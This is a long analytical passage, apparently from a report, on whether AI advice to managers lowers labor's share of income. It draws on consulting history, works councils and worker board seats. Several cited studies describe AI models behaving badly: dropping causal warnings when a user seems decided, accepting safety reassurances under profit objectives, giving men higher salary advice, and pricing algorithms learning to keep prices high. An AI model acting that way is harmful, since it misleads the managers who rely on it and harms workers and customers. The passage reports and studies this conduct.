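In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, Zhu, Chen and Zhang conclude the opposite, that labor's share rises with AI. They studied companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2008 to 2022. They measured adoption by counting how often 221 AI terms appeared in the part of each annual report where managers discuss the business.

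Managers write that part for investors, and they have reasons to mention AI whether or not they use it. A company that sells AI chips, or hopes to enter the market, will use many of the terms, while a factory that installs a scheduling system may use none. Companies also tend to write about AI when they are hiring engineers for it, so pay could rise before AI has changed how anyone works. Nearly all of the data predate ChatGPT.

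In this study, labor's share is pay divided by revenue, a ratio that averages 13%, rather than pay divided by value added. The ratio rises when a company stops reselling other firms' hardware and sells its own software instead, because less of its revenue goes to suppliers. The share of its value added that goes to workers might not change.

A bigger problem is that Zhu and colleagues controlled for each company's net profit and fixed assets as shares of its revenue. If AI moved income from workers to owners, it would do so largely by raising profit as a share of revenue, and the analysis removes that effect. With profit's share held constant, pay can take a larger share of revenue only if other costs, mainly purchases from suppliers, take a smaller share.

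The size of the effect doesn't make sense either. The paper reports that a 10-point rise in "AI intensity" goes with a 2.3-point rise in labor's share, but it measures AI intensity as the logarithm of a word count. Taken literally, the result implies that a typical difference between companies in that measure would raise labor's share by 28 points, twice the average share in the sample.

The Italian estimate is more useful than the Chinese one, despite its problems, because it uses value added and firms' own reports of whether they use AI. It suggests a modest fall in labor's share, consistent with the employers' plans in Germany, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

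### Is AI behind the record-low US share?

American labor's share was already falling in the early 2000s, long before firms could buy generative AI. In official figures published before the autumn revision, the share was 63.9% in early 2000, as Popular Information notes, and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the share had averaged 55.6% this decade as of late 2025. The drop from 63.9% to that average is about three times the drop from that average to 52.8%.

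Haver Analytics measures labor's share of income excluding taxes on production and imports. Its measure shows a fall from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and no further fall from AI as of early 2026. The official series includes those taxes, among them tariffs, in value added, so higher tariffs can lower the official share without moving any income from workers to owners. Tariffs may account for some of the decline since 2025.

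By a rough calculation, AI could explain only about a twentieth of the fall in labor's share since 2000. American firms that use AI have 32% of employment. If labor's share at each of them had fallen by 3.6%, the Italian estimate, the national share would have fallen by about 1.2%, or 0.6 points.

AI's effect over the past year is harder to judge. Labor's share fell by about 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The finance executives' answers imply that AI raised revenue per worker by 0.4–0.8% in 2025, and they expected that gain to roughly double in 2026. If value added rose by the same percentage and none of the gain went to wages, AI would have lowered labor's share by 0.2–0.4 points in 2025 and by 0.4–0.9 points in 2026. The top of the 2026 range would account for the whole fall.

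In the four-country survey, executives expected AI to raise productivity by less than 0.5% a year. If that forecast came true and workers got none of the gain, labor's share would fall by at most 0.3 percentage points a year. AI may well have contributed to the latest fall, but there are other explanations. Phillips points to workers' loss of bargaining power since the pandemic, when employers struggled to find staff. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the fall came from older automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring.

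Estimates based on firms that use AI also leave out the companies that sell it, which need few workers and so lower labor's share of national income as they grow. Daco thinks AI has so far only increased concentration among large firms. Roytburg reports that America's net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server doesn't increase value added, but selling the computing it produces does, and most of that income goes to the server's owner.

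### AI that does the work and AI that advises managers

Nearly all of this evidence mixes AI that does tasks with AI that advises managers. Ramp's records of payments to AI companies don't show whether a programmer or the chief executive uses the software. Firms in the Italian survey reported their main use of AI, but the estimates combine all the uses. The European survey also combines them, and it includes data analytics, which is often a form of decision support.

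Most studies that isolate one kind of AI look at AI that does tasks, such as coding assistants. The exposure scores that Azar and colleagues used measure whether a language model could do or speed up employees' work, so a firm could still score low even if its managers based all their decisions on AI advice.

More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Even that much could be enough for AI advice to affect their decisions about pay and staffing, such as whether to lay people off.

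Bonney and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of AI, because the Census survey had separate questions about business functions and workers' tasks. Among firms that used AI in some function, 45% used it in strategy, or about 8% of all American firms. Only sales and marketing was more common, at 52%. The most common uses in workers' tasks were writing, analyzing documents and searching for information.

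Firms that had built AI into their business functions, or had invested in changing their operations for it, were more likely to have shrinking employment. Workers' use of AI for tasks was not linked to shrinking employment after the researchers accounted for those two factors. This fits the idea that employment falls when managers reorganize the firm around AI, and not simply because employees have a chatbot.

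The link between AI use and falling employment could also mean that struggling firms turn to AI to cut costs. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, so either many did not recognize its effect or something else was reducing their employment. The business function in which a firm uses AI is also only a rough guide to whether the AI gives advice. AI in sales may write advertisements, and AI in strategy may only tidy up a presentation, which are tasks rather than advice. The link to falling employment covers all functions together, so AI used in strategy might have no effect on jobs, or a larger effect than AI used elsewhere.

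## Would AI advice amplify the effects of consulting?

In *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (The New Yorker, May 2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that consultancies help owners cut labor costs and let managers avoid responsibility for layoffs by saying that independent experts recommended them. AI could do the same for any company that buys it, and managers could blame the algorithm.

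*Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the part of Chiang's essay about remedies. Chiang thinks that making AI obedient would not help, because software that carefully checks what its owner wants can still help that owner make workers' lives worse. He also thinks it would not help if one developer built an AI that gave only socially useful advice. Large companies hire McKinsey because its solutions raise shareholder value, and they would choose a rival AI without that restriction for the same reason.

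### Whether the advice cuts labor costs

Human consultants are a poor example of Chiang's first claim. Average pay rose at Belgian firms that hired them, and labor's share did not clearly change. The claim fits business-trained chief executives much better, because pay fell at their companies without any gain in output. Unlike consultants, these executives could decide how to share profits.

The effects of AI on jobs and pay are also hard to find in national data. The Irish Times (2026) reported in August that redundancies were not unusually high in the United States or Britain, and that new claims for American unemployment benefits had fallen in July to their lowest weekly level since 1969. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in American occupations more exposed to language models, while unemployment did not change.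 Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell at exposed firms. Both results could be right if existing staff got raises while new recruits were offered less.

Firms may be cutting costs even with few layoffs, since they can also save by hiring fewer people or giving smaller raises. Most of this evidence also concerns AI that does the work, so we can infer little from it about AI that advises managers.

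### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Chiang's second claim is that AI, like consultants, can legitimize decisions managers already want to make. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons American employers give for job cuts. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data.

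| Announced US job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | about 54,800 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

Job cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by 160% while total job cuts fell by 41%. More than half of that drop came from government, which had cut far more jobs in 2025. Excluding government, AI's share of job cuts still rose from about 6% to 21%.

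The monthly figures vary widely. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November 2026, over 16 times as many as in October. One company may account for most of that increase. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and Ohio, where it is based, had 15,790 of the month's cuts. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the employers citing AI used to be mainly technology companies but now include consumer goods makers and insurers.

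Some employers may be citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that this was happening, but that AI was also displacing some workers (Fortune, 2026). He has an obvious interest in AI not being blamed. The research firm Oxford Economics also suggested, in a January report described by Fortune (2026), that some firms were citing AI to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" for investors rather than admit they had hired too many people.

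This only partly supports Chiang. Managers who cite AI may be hiding their own mistakes, but they are trying to impress investors more than to escape blame from workers. They also usually mean that AI can do the work, seldom that it recommended the layoffs. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and presented the cuts as foresight, predicting that most companies would soon "reach the same conclusion."

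Blaming AI for job cuts can also backfire. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer-service jobs. The staff union reported that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank reversed the decision and admitted it still needed the roles. Quartz quotes an adviser who thinks the worst result of AI washing is the loss of employees' trust.

Chiang's manager knows what they want and uses AI as cover, but some managers may simply do what the software recommends. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) cites research showing that people in aviation, medicine and the military tended to accept automated advice without checking it, especially when busy. Better AI may not solve this. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a theoretical result that motivating people to check AI carefully becomes prohibitively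 expensive as the AI gets more reliable. A manager who has stopped checking may sincerely believe that the software made the decision.

### Advice for firms that never hired consultants

Very few Belgian firms hired a strategy consultancy, and those that did typically spent hundreds of thousands of euros a year. AI advice is much cheaper. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) had ten language models manage simulated bank call centers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found plans worth an average of 5.3% of a center's costs for $0.46 a run, and the most expensive model, Claude Fable 5.1, cost $14.37 a run. A real company would also have to collect the data and carry out the plan.

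The Belgian averages imply that consulting lowered a client's labor share by 0.9%, or 0.54 percentage points for a firm that starts at 60%. As a rough estimate, the national labor share would fall by about 0.3 percentage points if AI advice had the same effect on firms producing half of a country's value added. Given the uncertainty in the Belgian estimates, the change could range from a fall of 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.8.

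If the advice lowered labor's share by about five points at the firms that took it, the same effect as a business-trained chief executive in the United States, the national share would fall by 2.5 points. That is an extreme case, because by 2016 such executives already ran the companies that employed 55% of workers at listed American firms. If AI advice only pushed managers toward goals these executives already have, it would change nothing at their companies. If the same 55% applied to the firms that took the advice, the national share would fall by about 1.1 points.

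Small firms could gain the most access to advice from AI, but they affect the national labor share the least. They may also benefit less from the advice. In Kenya, an AI adviser seems to have lowered the revenue and profit of weaker businesses. When a firm's profit falls and it doesn't cut pay, labor's share of its income rises, so bad advice can raise labor's share without making any worker better off.

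### When advised firms take business from others

AI advice could also lower the national labor share if it helps firms with low labor shares take business from others. Suppose two firms each have value added of $100 million, with labor shares of 50% and 70%. The first takes AI advice and grows by 15%, while the second loses customers and shrinks by 10%. Total pay rises slightly, from $120 million to $120.5 million, but total value added rises from $200 million to $205 million, so the firms' combined labor share falls from 60% to 58.8%.

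The table combines this reallocation effect with a change in the advised firm's own share.

| Change in the advised firm's own share | Fall in the joint share with no reallocation | Fall in the joint share with reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 points |
| −0.54 points, as implied for Belgian consulting | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| −5 points, as under US business-trained executives | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |

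The 4.0 figure is the least plausible, because companies did not grow faster under business-trained executives. Growth of 15% is also far more than consulting achieved in Belgium, where it raised revenue by an estimated 1.3% and the true effect could easily have been zero. If the first firm grew by 1.3% and the second did not shrink, reallocation would lower the joint share by less than 0.1 points.

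Reallocation can also raise labor's share. If the firm with the 70% share grew by 15% and the other shrank by 10%, their combined labor share would rise to 61.2%. The most productive firms tend to have low labor shares, so the effect of advice depends on whether it helps them pull ahead or helps other firms catch up. Consulting in Belgium raised productivity most at weaker firms, while the AI adviser in Kenya helped stronger businesses more.

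### Advice that continues for years

Most of the Belgian engagements ended within a year, but a company can consult software at every pay review. Suppose a firm would normally raise pay by 3% a year but follows its software's recommendation of 2.5%. Pay would be 2.4% lower than otherwise after five years and nearly 5% lower after ten.

Continuous advice could also help a firm keep its productivity gains. The Indian textile plants lost some of their new practices when managers left. Software that tracked those practices would remain for the next manager.

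### Many firms with the same adviser

If many firms rely on a few similar models, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Siddiqui and Perera asked every model to forecast the effects of the same changes to the simulated call centers. On average, the models got the direction of each effect right, but all overstated some effects. AI assistance for staff shortened calls by 8.6 seconds in the simulation, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 9.0 to 12.6 seconds. The models also predicted about five times as many repeat calls from customers who had dealt with an AI voice agent as the simulation produced.

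These errors could raise or lower staffing. A manager who expects too much from AI assistance may cut too many jobs, while one who expects too many repeat calls may decide against a voice agent. The "correct" answers depend partly on the researchers' assumptions about how well the AI tools work.

Similar software can also weaken competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices. In simulations, the algorithms learn to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own and then return to the high price, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Higher markups lower labor's share. By the formula Autor and colleagues use, raising a firm's markup over cost from 25% to 30% lowers its labor share by about 4%. Most of the research on pricing algorithms covers markets with two firms that use the same algorithm, and high prices are harder to sustain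 with more firms.

Advice that is right for each firm can hurt all of them. Suppose AI can do a $100 job for $30, saving the employer $70. Under Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values, the displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 of income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that automated the job loses only $3.50 of those sales.

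In the model, each further job is harder to automate than the last. Each firm keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs $66.50, but the ten firms together would earn the most if they stopped at $35. As a result, they automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would maximize their joint profit. Better forecasts would not stop them, because every firm in the model already knows that sales will fall. Owners lose income too, so labor's share falls by less than workers' income does.

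The result depends on how much of their lost income displaced workers replace. If they replaced all of it, the industry would lose no sales. American unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026, so many displaced workers may replace more than the 30% assumed in the example. The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When the researchers relax this assumption, they still find that firms automate too much.

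### How the user's goal changes the advice

A client can tell a consultant to find savings, and a manager can write the same instruction into a prompt. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested the effects of such instructions on eight AI models, which reviewed documents from a fictional manufacturer that contained ambiguous warning signs. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were below the official reporting threshold.

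Some prompts told the model that its main objective was to maximize profitability and warned it against both raising false alarms and missing real risks. Compared with prompts that gave no objective, these prompts raised the proportion of answers that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. The proportion that recommended informing the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

In a further test on four models, So tried other objectives and left out the warning about false alarms. "Maximize efficiency" and "maximize growth" each raised the proportion of reassuring answers by 9.7 percentage points. An objective that mentioned stakeholders raised it by 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance. An objective about safety alone had almost no effect. Briefly mentioning stakeholders may therefore do little to protect workers. But the experiments covered safety and compliance, not pay,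 and the profit objective hardly changed the answers of three of the eight original models.

Models also differ in their default answers about what a company is for. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that Claude strongly rejected the idea that shareholders come first, while LLaMA and DeepSeek accepted it. The answers changed substantially when the prompt described a particular company culture. This supports Chiang's point that one developer's principles cannot protect workers everywhere, since a company can choose another model or change the prompt.

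The law also limits which goals directors may pursue. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares countries whose company law derives from Britain's. Some put shareholders first, and others let directors consider employees' interests when doing so serves shareholders. In a third group, companies may choose to value employees' interests for their own sake. The strongest laws could require directors to consider those interests when they adopt AI.

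### What language models recommend on pay and layoffs

Okumura gave four models data showing that labor costs were 15% lower on average at firms that had adopted AI. The data did not show that AI was the cause, because the adopters differed from other firms in size and industry. When the prompt asked for help presenting a proposal to management, none of the 40 answers identified this problem. When the prompt asked for an academic assessment, the models pointed out such problems in at least 92% of answers across the study's six scenarios.

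The models could evidently identify the problem, but their answers left it out when the user seemed to have made up their mind. When the prompt in another business scenario asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI, 34 of 40 answers included a proper warning. A follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships also restored the warnings in 73–100% of answers, depending on the model. Managers can therefore get a second opinion by asking for one, but they have no reason to ask if they want a justification for layoffs.

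Models do not always comply with requests to cut costs. In one of Siddiqui and Perera's simulations, the finance department wanted to reduce payroll by 10%. GPT-6 Astra found that 15,957 weekday calls had come in between nine and midnight, when nobody was on duty. It declined to promise the payroll cut and moved existing staff hours to evenings and busy mornings. Over 13 weeks, the plan was worth $156,683 more than making no change.

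The researchers chose this run as an illustration, and their scoring system favored such an answer. A plan got no credit if service fell below a minimum standard. Unanswered calls and workers' pay both counted as costs, and the scoring placed no value on workers' income. The models could change staffing, opening hours and technology, but not wages. For most models, nearly all plans changed staffing, but the researchers do not report how often the plans reduced it.

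A small experiment shows how a legal minimum wage can shape AI advice. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a prompt suggested paying new recruits 2,180 yuan a month during probation, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, raised the figure to exactly 2,320, so in this one case the legal minimum determined the probation wage. For the months after probation, the model recommended 2,570 yuan, which it described as competitive.

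Models can also push pay up. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that inflated salary estimates for AI jobs could distort employers' pay comparisons. None of these studies measured how much of a productivity gain models advise firms to share with their workers, which matters most for labor's share.

### Consultancies that sell AI

Consultancies are already helping to sell AI. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a business it controls that sends engineers into companies to redesign their work around AI. Its investors include McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini, as well as private equity firms such as TPG and Advent. The new company started with more than $4 billion and is acquiring a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and specialists.

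A typical project begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. OpenAI's engineers then choose a few processes with the client's managers and build systems to run them. This is close to ordinary consulting because people help carry out the advice, so its effects may be more like those in Belgium than those of the chatbot in Kenya. The advice is also less independent, since the company that looks for the client's problems also sells the AI meant to solve them. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026), investors are guaranteed a return of at least 17.5%, which adds to the pressure to sell. Anthropic has a similar venture.

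OpenAI has access to many companies through its investment and consulting partners, which sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. It plans to bring the "most effective solution patterns" to more organizations. TechInformed reports that Bain's private equity clients and the companies they own will get priority access to its joint work with the venture. Earnings per worker fell after private equity buyouts in the United States, so some of the first firms to get this advice may have owners who already want lower labor costs. At those firms, it would be hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of the owners.

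### Reasons to expect little amplification

Giving advice to more firms multiplies whatever effect it has on each one. The Belgian study detected no fall in labor's share, and if the true effect is zero, giving the same advice to every firm in the country would not lower labor's share either. The calculations above produce large falls only if AI advice changes how firms share their profits or helps firms with low labor shares grow much faster than others.

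Competition may also pass the gains to customers. Suppose advice helps every bakery in a town bake 10% more bread per worker. If only one bakery had the advice, it could keep its price and earn more. When they all have it, competition may push the price down by about 9%, so that each worker still brings in the same revenue. With pay unchanged, labor's share stays the same, and everyone who buys bread gains, including the bakers. This would not happen if the bakeries' pricing software kept the price high.

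Workers can use AI advice too. It can give them some of the data that only employers had before, though employers may still have better data. For example, if a firm's value added is $100,000 per worker and a worker could earn $50,000 elsewhere, the bargaining formula pays her that $50,000 plus a fifth of the remaining $50,000, or $60,000 in total. If an AI adviser helps her find an employer that would pay $52,000, her pay rises to $61,600.

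The advice may not help all workers equally. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested salary advice from four models. In its first study, they recommended higher pay targets for men in all six combinations of occupation and age, and suggested more room for men to negotiate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the lowest and highest recommended salaries averaged $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Women who followed such advice could ask for less than men in the same job, even if both asked for more than they would have without it.

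## Unions, works councils and wage bargaining as limits on cost-cutting advice

An AI adviser may help one worker ask for a raise, but workers have usually resisted cost-cutting advice collectively, by striking, asking legislatures for bans and negotiating pay for whole industries. This resistance dates from the start of efficiency consulting. Economists have measured the effects of some of the institutions that now represent workers.

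### The stopwatch at the Watertown Arsenal

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer and one of the first management consultants, broke jobs into steps and timed each step with a stopwatch. Managers could then set a standard time for the job and pay a premium to workers who beat it. From time studies, managers learned how quickly a job could be done, which only workers had known before. A machinist who could finish a four-hour job in two had some control over his pace as long as his boss didn't know.

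The US Army began introducing Taylor's system at its arsenal in Watertown, Massachusetts, in 1908. Army officers had already tried his methods at some arsenals with almost no resistance from workers, according to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), a Swedish essay about Taylor's appearance before Congress. But in 1911 a foundry worker at Watertown refused to work while being timed with a stopwatch, and a walkout followed. Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action* traces the dispute from the foundry to Congress.

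Wilson's *Report favoring H. 25305* recommended that the House ban timing government employees' work with stopwatches. The limits Congress adopted in 1915 were conditions on military spending. The US Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Letter from the Secretary of War* (1915) concerns the Army clause against time studies and premium payments at government establishments. Business groups fought the clause, and the US Chamber of Commerce's *The National Chamber of Commerce* records a resolution urging Congress to reject it because it would prevent the study of efficient methods and forbid extra pay for skill and effort.

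The limits covered only government workshops, so private factories could go on timing their workers. They also stopped bonuses, which some workers may have liked. The War Department believed that the system had saved money at Watertown, so the ban probably cost the government money. An arsenal doesn't sell its output at a market price, so it has no profit to divide and no meaningful labor share. The episode shows that workers could stop a management method, but not that stopping it raised their pay.

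The argument was still going on in 1949. *H. R. 4839* (1949), a US House bill that went to the Armed Services Committee, would have forbidden the Navy to hire any outside person or firm to time its employees. The bill was only a proposal, but it would have directly limited consulting.

### Bedaux units and bonuses

Charles Bedaux, a French-American consultant, sold a more elaborate version of time study to factories in the United States and Europe between the wars. Ned Newitt's *1931*, a history of a strike in Leicester, England, describes how it worked there. One Bedaux unit was the amount of work a person should do in a minute. Workers got a bonus for anything above 60 units an hour.

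The consultant's rating of each job therefore determined how hard people had to work, and he could speed up the work by lowering the rating, without changing anyone's hourly wage. Suppose a knitter finishes six garments an hour. If the consultant rates each garment at 10 units, she reaches 60 units and earns a bonus on the seventh garment. If he rates it at 8 units, she has to finish seven and a half garments in the hour before any bonus starts.

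The best-known figures on the results of the Bedaux system come from an opponent, the Socialist Party of Great Britain. *"Bedaux" and the Workers* cites a 1937 magazine article reporting that output per worker rose by 50–75% in many cases and workers' earnings rose by 10–20%. The productivity figures originally came from the Bedaux company, which had an interest in reporting large gains.

Taken at face value, these figures imply a large fall in labor's share. If value added per worker rose as much as output did, a share of 60% would have dropped to between 38% and 48%. The actual fall was probably smaller, because firms that produce much more usually have to lower their prices. The workers also gained less than their higher pay suggests, since someone who does 50% more work for 20% more pay earns 20% less per unit of work. Some of the extra output came from better methods, but some came from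 working faster, and labor's share does not measure that added effort.

Workers struck against the system in places including Leicester, Norwich, Wolverhampton, Birmingham and the London districts of Acton and Silvertown. The Leicester strike was at Wolsey, a large maker of socks and knitwear that hired the Bedaux company in 1931. The hosiery union at first tried to deal with workers' grievances rather than reject the system outright, and Wolsey promised not to extend the system to its other factories until there was "reasonable satisfaction" with it.

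The strike began in December 1931 and lasted seven or eight weeks. The East Midlands Oral History Archive's *Industrial Relations in the Hosiery Industry* reports that 2,000 women and 1,000 men from other factories joined it. The BBC's *The Bedaux strike* treats the outcome as a victory over Wolsey's attempt to impose the system. But in an interview on another BBC page, William Lomax recalls that the system brought benefits to the factory floor after the strike. The strikers therefore seem to have changed how Wolsey used time study without ending it.

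Wiredrawers in Manchester who fought the same system did worse. Their strike began in 1934 and involved mass picketing, police intervention and great hardship, according to the Society for the Study of Labour History's *Manchester wiredrawers’ strike, 1934* (2020). Local shopkeepers nearly went bankrupt giving the strikers' families credit. In July 1936 the union agreed to encourage its members to take jobs at other firms instead of waiting to get their old ones back.

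One strike succeeded and the other failed, but we can't infer much about pay in general from either, because workers were most likely to strike where the system hurt them most. A better test would compare workers' earnings at factories where strikers won with earnings at similar factories where strikers lost.

### American advice for postwar Europe

After the Second World War, the American government exported management advice. Its Productivity Program sent European managers to see how American firms worked and helped European firms get American machines. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) studies the Italian part of the program, which ran from 1952 to 1958.

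Giorcelli compared firms that took part with eligible firms that lost their place because of an unexpected budget cut. This is a good comparison because the excluded firms had also wanted help. Firms that sent managers to the United States performed better for at least fifteen years. Firms that got only machines also improved, but their gains leveled off. Each kind of help had a larger effect when combined with the other.

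*Training from the 1950s worth 3.3% a year*, Gridium's blog post about the study, adds that firms with both kinds of help had higher employment than firms with only one, so the advice doesn't seem to have worked mainly by cutting jobs.

The gains may have been large enough to affect labor's share. In *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US*, Giorcelli found that participating firms in Britain, France, Germany and Italy claimed productivity gains of 5–10% a year, though they may have exaggerated to please their sponsor. If value added per worker did grow by 5% a year for five years while pay grew by 0.5% a year, labor's share would fall from 60% to about 48%. If a union won raises of 2.5% a year, it would fall only to about 53%.

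Giorcelli's results on firm performance don't show which of these is closer to what happened. The American government had a reason to want workers to gain. UCLA Economics' *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer* notes that the program was part of an effort to help Europe recover and prevent the spread of communism, and higher profits with flat wages would hardly have helped with that. Unions were split over the program. In Britain, union officials joined managers on missions to American factories, while Italy's largest union federation, which was Communist-led, opposed the program. To find out what the unions achieved, a researcher would have to compare wage growth at participating firms with strong unions and at those with weak ones.

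### Worker seats on German company boards

Today's institutions are easier to study because laws often apply to some firms but not to similar ones. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) review the evidence, much of it their own, in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*.

A large German company has an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half at larger ones, though shareholders can break a tie at the larger companies. The supervisory board takes part in big decisions about investment and outsourcing, so worker directors might be able to stop a plan that consultants recommended.

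Until 1994, most German stock corporations, including small ones, had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform dropped that requirement for small stock corporations founded after August 10, 1994, but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. As a check, it also examines limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect.

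Pay was 0.4–2.3% higher at companies with worker directors, depending on the method, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The main comparisons rule out a gain of more than about 4%. By contrast, American unions typically raise their members' pay by 10–20%. Labor's share was three percentage points lower at companies with worker directors than at those without them, where it averaged 73%. The 95% range for that difference runs from nine points lower to three points higher, so there is no sign that board seats protected labor's share.

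Rent sharing did not change either. At the younger companies, 10% higher value added per worker went with about 0.7% higher pay. The figure was almost the same at companies with worker directors.

Jäger and colleagues reported in an early version of their study that worker directors reduced outsourcing. In the revised version, they used a smaller sample of firms for the financial results and found no effect on outsourcing. The share of staff in food, cleaning, security and logistics jobs was no higher at companies with worker directors. It would have been higher if those directors had kept such jobs in-house.

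Companies with worker directors also had much more equipment and other fixed capital per worker. Critics had predicted the opposite, because owners who expect workers to take more of the profit have less reason to invest.

Jäger and Schoefer offer several reasons for the small effects. Shareholders can always outvote the worker directors. Many European firms already consult workers informally. Industry agreements and labor law may also have solved some of the problems that board seats would otherwise address.

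Worker directors might have more influence if they had as many votes as shareholders. Germany introduced this arrangement in coal, iron and steel in 1951, and Jäger and colleagues cite a study by Jan Svejnar that found it raised wages by about 6%. The study compared average wages across whole industries, so other postwar changes in coal and steel could have affected the result.

Worker directors could still protect pay at firms where managers want to cut costs, even though the German study found no effect on average pay. Suppose a quarter of companies have chief executives who would otherwise hold pay down by 2.3%, as business managers did in Denmark, and worker directors prevent all of it. Average pay across all the companies would be about 0.6% higher, which is well within the range of effects consistent with the German results. To detect such protection, researchers would have to study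 companies that hired consultants or appointed business managers, and test whether workers lost less where they had seats on the board.

### Worker voice in Finland

Finland has had a softer system since 1991. Workers at firms with at least 150 employees have a right to representation in management, but the firm and its workers negotiate the form. Most chose an advisory council. If the two sides can't agree, workers may appoint a fifth of the members of the board or the management group. Their representatives have no say over managers' pay, workers' wages or strikes.

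Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms above and below 150 employees before and after the law. By the spring of 1992, about 62% of firms with 150 to 199 employees had set up some form of representation, and another 19% planned to. The estimates cover all firms above the threshold, including those that set up no representation.

Labor productivity rose by about 6.7% (95% range roughly 0.6% to 12.8%). Average pay rose by 2.4%, mostly among lower earners. Adjusted for changes in the workforce, the pay increase was 1.6% and only marginally significant. Profit margins did not change. The share of workers who lost their jobs without finding another right away fell by about two percentage points, or 14%.

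Finland was in a deep recession in the early 1990s, so the effect on job losses may be specific to hard times. But a recession is also when firms look for costs to cut. Workers' representatives told the researchers that avoiding layoffs was one of their main aims. They could not veto a layoff, so they must have influenced managers by giving or getting information. For example, workers who would otherwise suspect a bluff may agree to shorter hours if a manager shows them the accounts.

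Bijnens and colleagues suggest that consultants sometimes do something similar. One consultant they surveyed said that recommendations often come from the client's own staff, and that consultants help by presenting them coherently to decision-makers. The table compares the average effects of worker representation in Germany and Finland with those of consulting in Belgium. The changes in labor's share are percentages of its starting level, and those for Finland and Belgium are calculated from the figures for pay and productivity.

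| Outcome | Board seats, Germany | Worker voice, Finland | Consulting, Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +0.4% to +2.3% | +2.4% | +2.7% |
| Labor productivity | +2% to +8% | +6.7% | +3.6% |
| Labor's share | −4% | −4% | −0.9% |

None of the changes in labor's share is reliably different from zero, and the German productivity figures are very imprecise. Still, institutions that give workers a voice do not necessarily raise labor's share. If Finnish representatives helped firms produce 6.7% more per worker and pay rose by 2.4%, workers were better off even though their share fell. Employers do not seem to have minded the law much, since firms did not keep their headcount just below 150 to avoid it.

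Jäger and Schoefer report that a 2015 French law that put workers on the boards of large firms had similar effects, even though French labor relations are more hostile. They also followed 14 European countries around ten major reforms between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant change in wage growth or labor's share. Those national estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

### Works councils

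Works councils represent workers inside a workplace, separately from the board. German workers can elect one in any establishment with at least five employees, and about 40% of workers have one. A council shares decisions on working hours, leave schedules, monitoring and dismissal procedures, which a consultant's report or a scheduling program is likely to affect.

The effect of works councils on pay is harder to measure than that of board seats because workers decide whether to set up a council. They may do so because the firm is profitable and they want a share, or because they expect layoffs. A comparison of firms with and without councils would mix the council's effect with the effects of profits and expected layoffs. The 1994 reform can't be used to separate them because it changed the rules for board seats but not for councils. According to Harju and colleagues, the evidence is mixed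 on whether stronger rights such as those of councils raise wages.

Finland extended workplace representation to smaller firms in 2008, and the effects were limited. But Finnish representatives can only ask questions and give their views, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of German councils, which can block some decisions.

Works councils clearly have the legal power to delay or change a reorganization, but there is no comparably good evidence that they reduce the pay or jobs workers lose in it.

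### Industry agreements

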